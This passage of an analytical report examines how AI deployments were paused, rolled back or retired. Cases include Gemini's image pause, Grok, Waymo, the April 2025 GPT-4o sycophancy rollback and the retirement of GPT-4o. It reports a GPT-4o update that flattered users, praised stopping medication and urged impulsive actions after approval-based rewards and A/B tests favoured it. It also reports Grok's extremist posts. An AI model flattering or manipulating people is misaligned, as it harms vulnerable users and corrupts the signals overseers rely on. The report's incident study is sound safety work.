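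The same boundary limited the British regulator, Ofcom, which opened an investigation of X on January 12. On February 3 it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. The investigation of X was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

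### California takes Waymo off the freeway

A regulator can also order a company to give up one part of a deployment. On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

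Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the United States, although the order applied only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Rides on city streets continued everywhere.

The legal boundary already existed, because California approves driverless services for a particular operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger domain, covering more of the state and a new type of vehicle. Because the state grants permission in parts, it can also withdraw one part. The technical boundary is simple too, since freeways are marked on a map and a car can plan a route that avoids them. Switching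 off Waymo's freeway trips needs no separate model, unlike switching off Gemini's pictures.

But the DMV restricted the cars by type of road, although the fault is in how they respond to closures and police. City streets have roadworks too. The DMV presumably judged the danger greater on freeways, where traffic is faster, and its order is best understood as a way to contain the most dangerous cases.

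In October 2023, by contrast, the DMV suspended all driverless activity by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, as InsideEVs reported. One of Cruise's cars had struck a woman whom a hit-and-run driver had already hit. The department said the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had not at first disclosed all the video of the accident. A narrow restriction relies on the operator to report honestly on everything that stays switched on, so doubts about Cruise's candour may have made one harder to justify.

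Since July 2026, California's rules have also allowed "incremental enforcement actions" against driverless-car companies after repeated or severe violations, up to suspension and revocation, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

### When a feature pause works

| Case | What the correction removed | Speed | What continued | Terms of return |
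|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 2024 | All images of people | About a day after the outcry | Text and other images | Testing, with no published pass mark |
| Muse Image, 2026 | Use of public Instagram accounts as references | Three days after launch | The rest of the image generator | None; Meta discontinued the function |
| Grok on X, 2026 | Free access, then edits of real people in revealing clothing | At least five days after the outcry, then about another week | Image tools in Grok's app and on its website | None; X said it would no longer allow these edits |
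| Waymo, 2026 | Driverless freeway rides | Six days after the first November incident | Rides on city streets | Proof of effective corrections, with no date |

When a company wants to switch off a feature, how clearly that feature is separated from others appears to matter more than its size. Google stopped generating a large category of images in a day because it could recognise requests for pictures of people and controlled the only generator the app used for them. X could act just as directly on its own account, but the same ability was available elsewhere. To be able to pause a feature, a company therefore needs to know everywhere people can reach it and have one switch that covers all those places.

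It also helps if few other products depend on the feature. Google withdrew Gemini's images of people three weeks after launching the feature, and Meta acted before opening Muse Image to advertisers. Li reported that by early 2025 Google had added the generation of people to Gmail, Docs, Slides and other office software. Pausing it now would interrupt people's work in several products, even if switching it off were no harder.

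The product must also remain useful without the feature. Gemini still worked as a chatbot when it couldn't generate pictures of people, and Waymo could still carry passengers without using freeways, though some journeys took longer. When the faulty function is the main reason people use a product, pausing it is close to shutting the product down, and the company has more to lose. X may have felt some pressure to keep its feature running. Its head of product announced record engagement on January 6, during the surge of images, although he did not mention them.

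None of these conditions guarantees an early decision. The Gemini feature ran for three weeks before ridicule on social media prompted Google to pause it. An easy switch lets a company correct a fault faster but does little to help it detect the fault sooner.

### Blocked uses and pauses without an end

One objection to pausing a feature is that everyone loses it, even when the fault affects only some requests. For six months, Gemini users could not generate a picture of a teacher in a classroom or a person walking a dog, though nobody had complained about such pictures in general. Platformer had already argued that chatbots were too restrictive for adults, and warned that people who could not use them as they wished would turn to worse alternatives. One example was Gab, a right-wing platform whose new chatbots had instructions to deny the Holocaust.

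How much weight this deserves depends on the harm. Gemini's faulty pictures were embarrassing and misleading, and a warning label on historical images might have been enough while Google fixed the problem. With Grok, each additional day meant more abuse of real people. Conger and colleagues reported that no earlier tool had Grok's reach or ease of use, and a complete pause would have removed both. Some determined users would have gone to existing tools for undressing people in photos, but that is a weak reason to keep supplying everyone else.

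A pause can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A bad relaunch would bring the company fresh criticism, while the burden of waiting falls on scattered users who may stop asking for the feature. For free users of Gemini, the reason for the restriction changed during the wait. In February 2024, Google was withholding pictures of people because they were faulty. Later, it used the refusal message to tell free users that the function was in early access and invite them to subscribe. Testing a repaired feature with a smaller group first is reasonable, and Google said it wanted feedback from early users. But this also gave Google a commercial reason to keep the function behind a subscription after the safety reason had weakened. Cruise's suspension ended with the company losing both its permit to carry passengers without a driver and its permit to test without one, according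 to the California State Assembly.

A company could reduce this risk by stating, when it announces a pause, what evidence would end it and when it will next review the decision. In its order to Waymo, the DMV specified the evidence but gave no timetable. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

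A fixed end date for a suspension would be a mistake. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen such incursions. It resumed freeway service later in the year, but by November its cars were entering closures again despite the repair. A review date should therefore require the company to publish its evidence and decide whether to restore the feature or keep it off.

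## Returning to an earlier model version, as with GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Three days later OpenAI tried to curb this with a new system prompt, and on April 28 it started returning everyone to the version it had released in March. OpenAI had to replace the model because the fault could appear in a reply on any subject, whereas Google had been able to pause one feature of Gemini and leave the chatbot running.

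### Five days in April

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Rollout begins | Detection |
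| Friday, April 25 | Rollout reaches everyone; users complain of flattery | Detection |
| Saturday, April 26 | OpenAI monitors use and feedback | Detection and decision |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI decides to go back to the March version | Decision |
| Late Sunday night | New system prompt | Carrying out, by containment |
| Monday, April 28 | Rollback begins | Carrying out |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Rollback is complete for free users, with paid users to follow | Carrying out |
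| After the rollback | The update's other improvements are missing | Bringing the function back |

It is hard to say exactly when detection ended. OpenAI wrote that the problem was clear by Sunday, after two days of monitoring. But The Decoder (2025) reported on Saturday, April 26, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted the model still "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, and had promised a fix. The company therefore knew about the flattery by Saturday, but apparently took another day to conclude that the update was bad enough to withdraw.

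The rollback left users with a working chatbot, but it also removed useful changes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update had also improved scientific and mathematical problem-solving and changed when the model saved memories. The notes do not record OpenAI restoring these changes separately. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. The loss was probably minor for most people, since the March version could do the same kinds of work.

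ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a five-day fault could reach a very large number of people.

### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI updates a chat model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may measure correctness, helpfulness, safety or whether users like the answer. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

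The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, although neither signal's scores have changed.

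Interconnects quoted the AI researcher John Schulman, who thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings have this weakness because users rate answers to their own prompts. A stranger asked to judge a reply to someone else's business plan has less reason to enjoy the praise.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a similar one, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI's account does not describe any experiment that removed the factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

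### Why the tests passed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

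OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their behaviour with that of others. Users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Like the new reward signal, these measures relied on the approval of the person being flattered, so a model could do better in the test because it was more flattering.

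A simulation in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* shows how often such a test can let harmful updates through. Harmful updates had a true effect of −0.10. When the test overrated every update by 0.25, a harmful one appeared to gain 0.15, above the required 0.05. A rule that used the test's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, each with ten candidate updates. Another rule estimated the test's bias by comparing it with a more trustworthy assessment, corrected for that bias, and accepted no harmful updates.

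The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimate. In a further simulation, where the estimate came from unrepresentative samples and was far too low, the corrected rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 runs. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that OpenAI needed an independent judgment of its A/B results more than a larger A/B test.

Before OpenAI launches a model, experienced staff talk to it and judge how it behaves. Some of them said the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the test results were favourable. OpenAI went with the test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

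Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal review. If the employees are right, someone at OpenAI had noticed the problem before the launch, and the main failure was the decision to launch anyway.

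### Containment by system prompt

Willison (2025) published the prompt wording from before and after OpenAI's Sunday-night change. OpenAI replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin at first blamed the old system prompt for the behaviour. The company later confirmed that the prompt's "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and other observers said the phrase had been there for much longer. The new prompt was a temporary measure that could help even though the first diagnosis was wrong.

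Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that a team be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. The team then extends the fix to related problems within 24 hours and repairs the source over days or weeks. Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage, because a model's answers vary and one successful test proves little.

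OpenAI said the new prompt mitigated much of the harm, but it published no measurements from before and after the change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledged that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training. The new prompt could discourage flattery, but the model's weights still reflected the training that had caused it.

A prompt change can also introduce a fault. In April 2026, Anthropic told the model in Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. After users complained about quality, it ran a broader set of tests, and scores on one fell 3%, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A prompt written over a weekend to contain an incident gets far less testing than this instruction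 did.

### What a version rollback needs

To return to an earlier version, a developer must have kept its weights and must load them onto enough servers to handle current traffic. The developer then moves users' requests to those servers, usually in stages, so that an overload or error affects only some people. The prompts, tools and memory around the model must also still work with the older version.

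OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours, which the company attributed to managing stability and avoiding new problems. Free users got the old version first, according to Altman's post in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). Users who wait during a rollback keep the faulty model, whereas those who wait during a gradual release keep one that works. The prompt change on Sunday night made a slower and safer switch more acceptable.

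Restoring an earlier model also requires servers that run it correctly. In August and September 2025, three overlapping infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ (2025). A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted some output, and a compiler bug affected another model for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed across the several types of hardware Anthropic uses to run Claude. Restoring older weights would probably not have helped, because the older model would have run on the same faulty systems.

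Prompts can be specific to a version too. Anthropic wrote its length limits while preparing for Opus 4.7, but they also reduced the older Opus 4.6's score by 3%. The company now tries to confine such instructions to the model they are meant for. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service, so users got the old weights with new instructions rather than the exact March setup.

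*Evidence-Governed Adoption* says that if an update has also changed the memory, the developer may need to restore a saved copy or convert the new entries back to the old format. It recommends practising and testing recovery instead of assuming that an old version will work.

Rolling back GPT-4o was fairly easy because the March version had been the default until a few days earlier, so the rest of ChatGPT had had little time to change. Returning to a version from a year before would have been harder, even with the model file intact.

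### The March version was sycophantic too

After the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. These included the March version, known internally as GG, which OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A version rollback removes or restores an update as a whole, so OpenAI could not use one to remove the flattery and keep those gains.

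Gradual drift of this kind is possible even when every update passes a test. Suppose a company compares each update only with the version just before it and accepts a loss of up to 2 points on an honesty test. After five updates, honesty could have fallen by 10 points. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* proposes comparing important qualities with a fixed reference version instead. If the company later adopts a new reference, it must test that version against the old one and count any loss it allows:

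Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + …)

Q is the score for the protected quality, A is the current version and A₀ is the original reference. ε is the loss allowed against the current reference, and each ρ is the loss allowed when one reference replaced another. With a single reference and a tolerance of 2 points, the total loss stays within 2 points after any number of updates, as long as the tests' statistical assumptions hold. But the limit protects only qualities the company has chosen to measure, and OpenAI was not yet measuring sycophancy when it launched the April 2025 update.

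OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the faster of the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with that GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paid users. Months after the rollback, GPT-4o was therefore producing sycophantic replies at roughly three to four times the GPT-5 model's rate.

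The comparison does not show how much of the problem the rollback removed, because OpenAI gave no score for the withdrawn April version. OpenAI also did not say whether "the most recent" GPT-4o was exactly the restored version. In addition, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the new model may do better on this measure than at avoiding flattery in general.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, and three died. The reporting covers the spring and summer of 2025, and at least one of those who died had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March. The cases are therefore weak evidence about the few days when the April version was in use, but they suggest that a serious problem existed before its release and continued after its rollback.

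### Advice, conversations and memories

The April version praised users even when they said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If someone acted on such a reply, restoring the earlier version did not reverse their decision or tell them that the advice was bad.

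Neither of OpenAI's two public accounts mentions contacting affected users. Finding them would have meant searching private conversations for harmful advice. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Earlier replies in a chat can influence later ones, as in Bing's long sessions, so the restored model may continue the flattery when a user reopens a chat from that weekend. A saved memory that the user has a brilliant business plan could likewise affect advice given weeks later. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

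OpenAI could have restored everyone's memories to their state on April 23, but that would have deleted accurate facts that people had saved since then. Reviewing only the entries from those days would have preserved more, but it would have required examining personal information for a very large number of users. OpenAI mentions neither option in its accounts. Leaving the memories alone may have been reasonable, but it kept part of the April version's output in use.

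### Other reversals in 2025 and 2026

| Change | Time in use before correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| New version of OpenAI's o4-mini, June 2025 | Less than a week | Return to the earlier version |
| Outdated instructions in xAI's Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Bot paused, instructions removed |
| Shorter thinking time in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, January 2026 | 25 days | Earlier setting restored |
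| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | 34 days | Higher default restored |
| Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | Bug fixed |
| Length limits in Claude Code's prompt, April 2026 | 4 days | Instruction removed |

Settings and prompts are easier to change back than weights, but some of these corrections took much longer than the GPT-4o rollback. The time taken seems to depend mostly on how visible the fault was. Grok posted extremist statements in public. Claude Code's faults affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

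Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, a bug made it keep clearing reasoning at every turn, so the model continued working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately and explained the change to users in the product. People soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, and the company eventually restored the previous one. It therefore spent most of the 34 days deciding whether to reverse the change.

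Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers on April 23, 2026. The reset partly compensated for the harm, since the bug had probably used up people's allowances too quickly, but it could not return the time programmers had spent on poor code.

xAI contained its problem more forcefully than OpenAI had. An update on July 7, 2025 had brought old instructions back into use, and the company temporarily disabled the Grok bot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It then removed the old code and restructured the system. The Decoder reported that the updated prompt told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and always assume bias in the media, so xAI revised the bot's instructions as well as removing the faulty ones. Pausing the bot took it away from everyone, but this was easier to justify for extremist posts than it would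 have been for flattery.

OpenAI withdrew the new version of o4-mini because its automatic monitoring tools found an increase in content flags, which mark replies that may break its rules. In April, OpenAI's launch process had no comparable test for flattery. All these examples involve faults that developers noticed and chose to describe, so they probably make detection look faster than it usually is.

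### Which promised changes followed

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when those problems were hard to measure. It also promised sycophancy tests, an optional early testing phase for some updates, and fuller announcements that include known limitations.

OpenAI did go on to test for sycophancy. It reported sycophancy scores for GPT-5, and when it later made that model's tone warmer, it announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A user quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described a further update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65–80%. These publications show that OpenAI now measures such behaviour, but they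 are weaker evidence that a bad result would stop a launch, since the system card's section on sycophancy gives no passing score.

OpenAI's announcements of model updates improved, though unevenly. In August 2024, it had described one GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it could not yet explain exactly how the answers differed. After the April incident, OpenAI included even small changes to system prompts in its release notes. A June 2025 entry on voice conversations listed known limitations, but entries on GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant in February and March 2026 described only improvements. The notes up to May 2026 do not mention an optional early testing phase, although OpenAI could have run one without listing it.

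OpenAI also kept an earlier promise to let users choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. This may satisfy people who want a warmer chatbot without making a warmer personality the default for everyone, but people vulnerable to flattery can still choose it.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily return visits were among the measures that had favoured the sycophantic version in April.

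## Users' attachment to a model that is withdrawn

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The version of GPT-4o that the company had withdrawn in April was only a few days old, but by August people had used GPT-4o for more than a year, and many protested that they had lost a friend or partner. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to paying customers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT permanently on February 13, 2026.

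Attachment here means an emotional bond with a particular model or AI character. Someone attached to one model may not accept another as a replacement, even if it does the same tasks equally well. Naito (2025) argued in *The GPT-4o Shock* that such bonds shorten the period in which companies and regulators can still change a system, because users come to see any change as the loss of a companion. If so, a step that widens deployment could become irreversible even though the company can still switch the model off.

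### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI gave no warning of the August removal, and complaints soon filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Some people had lost a tool that suited their work. Willison quoted a commenter who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and role-play and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt both. Others felt a more personal loss, including a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

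By Sunday, August 10, Sam Altman had promised to bring the model back. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, dates the partial restoration earlier, to within 24 hours. Altman conceded it was a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on in their work.

Free users did not get GPT-4o back, and from September even paying customers did not always get the model they had chosen. OpenAI had introduced a router, a program that decides which model answers a message. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that Nick Turley confirmed on September 27 that the router could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional. A subscriber who chose GPT-4o would usually still get it for help with a short story, but might get a different model when talking about a bereavement. The router therefore partly reversed the restoration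 of GPT-4o for people who used it mainly for emotional support.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later. It said that it had built the warmth and creative help people missed into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ITPro recalled that Altman had promised the previous August to give plenty of notice before any later removal. Fifteen days was more notice than users got the first time, when there was none, but less than the minimum of several months that Platformer had called for.

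More than 21,000 people signed a petition against the retirement of GPT-4o, according to Entrepreneur, which also reported that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention the model. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its announcement and did not change the retirement date. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API for the time being.

### How many people still used GPT-4o

OpenAI gave the percentage of users, 0.1%, but not the number. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated about 100,000 people from an estimated 100 million daily users. Other press reports calculated 800,000 from roughly 800 million weekly users.

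The lower estimate is slightly too low. Each weekly user uses ChatGPT on at least one day in seven, so 800 million weekly users means an average of at least 114 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users, at least 114,000 people chose GPT-4o on an average day. 800,000 is right only if OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, or if nearly everyone used ChatGPT every day. The true number was probably between 114,000 and 800,000.

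The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o, because free users could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The figure excludes people who lost the model in August and never subscribed.

### What the protesters wrote

Wu collected 61,846 original posts from X with the hashtag #keep4o, published between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories.

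| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public interest and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Relationships were the most common reason, but most posts that gave a reason did not mention them. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46.3% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42.1% called for access to GPT-4o, and 20.9% opposed changes such as the router. Only 1.1% called for compensation or another remedy for the loss, so a refund would have met very few of the protesters' demands.

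The results describe posts rather than people, since the 6,270 accounts averaged almost ten posts each. Wu has also only begun to check the classification. One person and five language models agreed fairly well on the reasons in 200 posts, but nobody has yet run the same check on the demands.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts from the August protest, written by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for practical purposes, and 6% did both. Some users had named their chatbot and believed that its identity depended on the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

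Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording about choice, such as "forced", the share was 51.6%. Expressions of grief were about equally common whether or not a post mentioned choice. These are only correlations between words in the same posts, but they suggest that the protest mixed anger at how OpenAI had acted with sadness about losing the model. Giving users advance notice and a choice of models might reduce the anger more than the sadness.

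Naito compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days of the protest and found language of attachment in 78.4% of the Japanese posts and 38.2% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a stronger emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture, but did not test that explanation. The coding method may also have widened the gap, because Naito assigned ambiguous posts to the category with the stronger emotional tone, and posts with an ambiguous tone were more common in Japanese. That rule alone probably doesn't explain a difference of 40 percentage points, but such a small sample, mostly from X, cannot show how Japanese and English-speaking users differ in general.

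### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies on a scale from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be due to chance.

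The models differed more in how they handled risk. Scores for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini. Scores for safe advice, which are higher when a model leaves medical questions to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8.

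The experiment does not show that the protesters imagined the change. Every model had a system prompt instructing it to be warm, which may have hidden differences in how warm the models would be without it. All the empathy scores were close to the maximum, leaving little room for one model to stand out. No human experts checked the automated scores, and one of the researchers founded the company that makes the scoring tool. Subscribers who lost GPT-4o in February moved mostly to GPT-5.2, which the study did not include. People may also have missed something other than empathy, such as the model's humour or familiar phrasing.

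Keeping GPT-4o available spared attached users a loss, but it also kept in use a model that seems to have been worse at detecting when someone was in danger. OpenAI's router may have reduced that risk by sending sensitive conversations to other models, though some attached users objected to being rerouted.

### Replika's partial restoration in 2023

An earlier case involved Replika, an AI companion app. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) described a man whose companion of three years began to rebuff him one day in early February. He had marked the two of them as married in the app.

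De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, the average number of negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. People were posting more overall, but the share of posts that were negative also rose, by 11 percentage points. Over the same weeks of 2022, that share had fallen by one point. This is good evidence that the update caused the reaction on the forums, though people who post there may be more attached than other users.

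The same researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a scale of 0 to 100, the users rated how much they would mourn their Replika at 64, higher than a favourite car, app or game character but lower than a pet, at 75. The company's chief executive helped recruit them through Replika's official forums, and people often misjudge how they would feel about an imagined loss.

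On March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka allowed some users to return to the earlier version. The option was open only to people who had signed up before February 1, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users their partners back "exactly the way they were", according to TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back*.

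Luka restored the earlier state for existing users and kept the correction in place for new ones. OpenAI took a less strict approach in August 2025, when it kept GPT-5 as the default but let any subscriber select GPT-4o. Both arrangements let people who were attached to the old version keep it, while fewer new people would become attached. This makes a later removal easier, because the group that would suffer most from it should shrink over time.

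### How far attachment prevented a reversal

Naito's argument fits the events of August well, but those of February less well. In August, OpenAI wanted everyone to use a newer model, but it restored GPT-4o within days because users objected. In February, 190 days after its first attempt, it removed GPT-4o despite the petition and thousands of messages from the model's supporters. The delay had no technical cause. Users' attachment had made the removal more damaging to OpenAI, and by February the company was willing to accept that damage.

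By then, most people had moved to newer models, OpenAI had added style settings, and it had given some notice. It is unclear which mattered most. If a tenth of users had still chosen GPT-4o, instead of a thousandth, OpenAI might have backed down again. The outcome therefore shows that a company can withdraw one of several models from a general-purpose chatbot when few people still use it. Withdrawing something central to a companion app is probably harder, because attachment is common there and is the purpose of the product. Luka restored the feature it had removed after seven weeks, but only for users who had already had it.

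The burden of the retirement also fell very unevenly. OpenAI could concentrate on its newer models, and most users had already left GPT-4o, but a much smaller group lost something they experienced as a relationship. Delaying the retirement also harmed people, though they may have been different people, such as users in crisis whose danger GPT-4o failed to detect.

Attachment can also outlast the product. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were setting up their own versions of GPT-4o through the API before the retirement. Others try to move a companion to another company's model by copying old conversations and descriptions of its personality. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a user who felt they had partially "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini. A home-made version that uses the API would not pass through ChatGPT's router,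 so removing a model from ChatGPT may leave its most attached users with fewer safeguards.

### A small group with possibly severe losses

Few people protested compared with the size of ChatGPT's audience. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection, gathered over eight months, equal about 5% of the lowest plausible number of people choosing GPT-4o on a single day. People who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post about it. A company that measured harm by the volume of complaints would probably overestimate how many people a change had hurt, and might keep a faulty model running for everyone.

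But a low usage figure does not measure how badly the withdrawal affected each person. By February, people with a weak preference for GPT-4o had had six months to stop using it, so those who remained were probably the most attached. The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy users might be fine after losing a favourite chatbot, but that some others could grieve as they would for a friend and lose support they relied on. If one in a hundred of the remaining users reacted that strongly, that would be more than a thousand people.

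Users' grief does not prove that removing a model was wrong. Someone whose chatbot encourages a delusion may be deeply attached to it and still be better off without it. A fair judgment of GPT-4o's retirement would require comparing how its users were doing some months later with how similar people who had kept access were doing. None of these studies followed individual users in that way.

On the evidence available, the small share of users still choosing GPT-4o each day (0.1%) was a good reason to stop offering it to the public, but not to assume that those users needed little help. OpenAI could identify their accounts, so it could have offered them a longer transition or information about other support without delaying the retirement for everyone.

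### Notice, overlap and tapering

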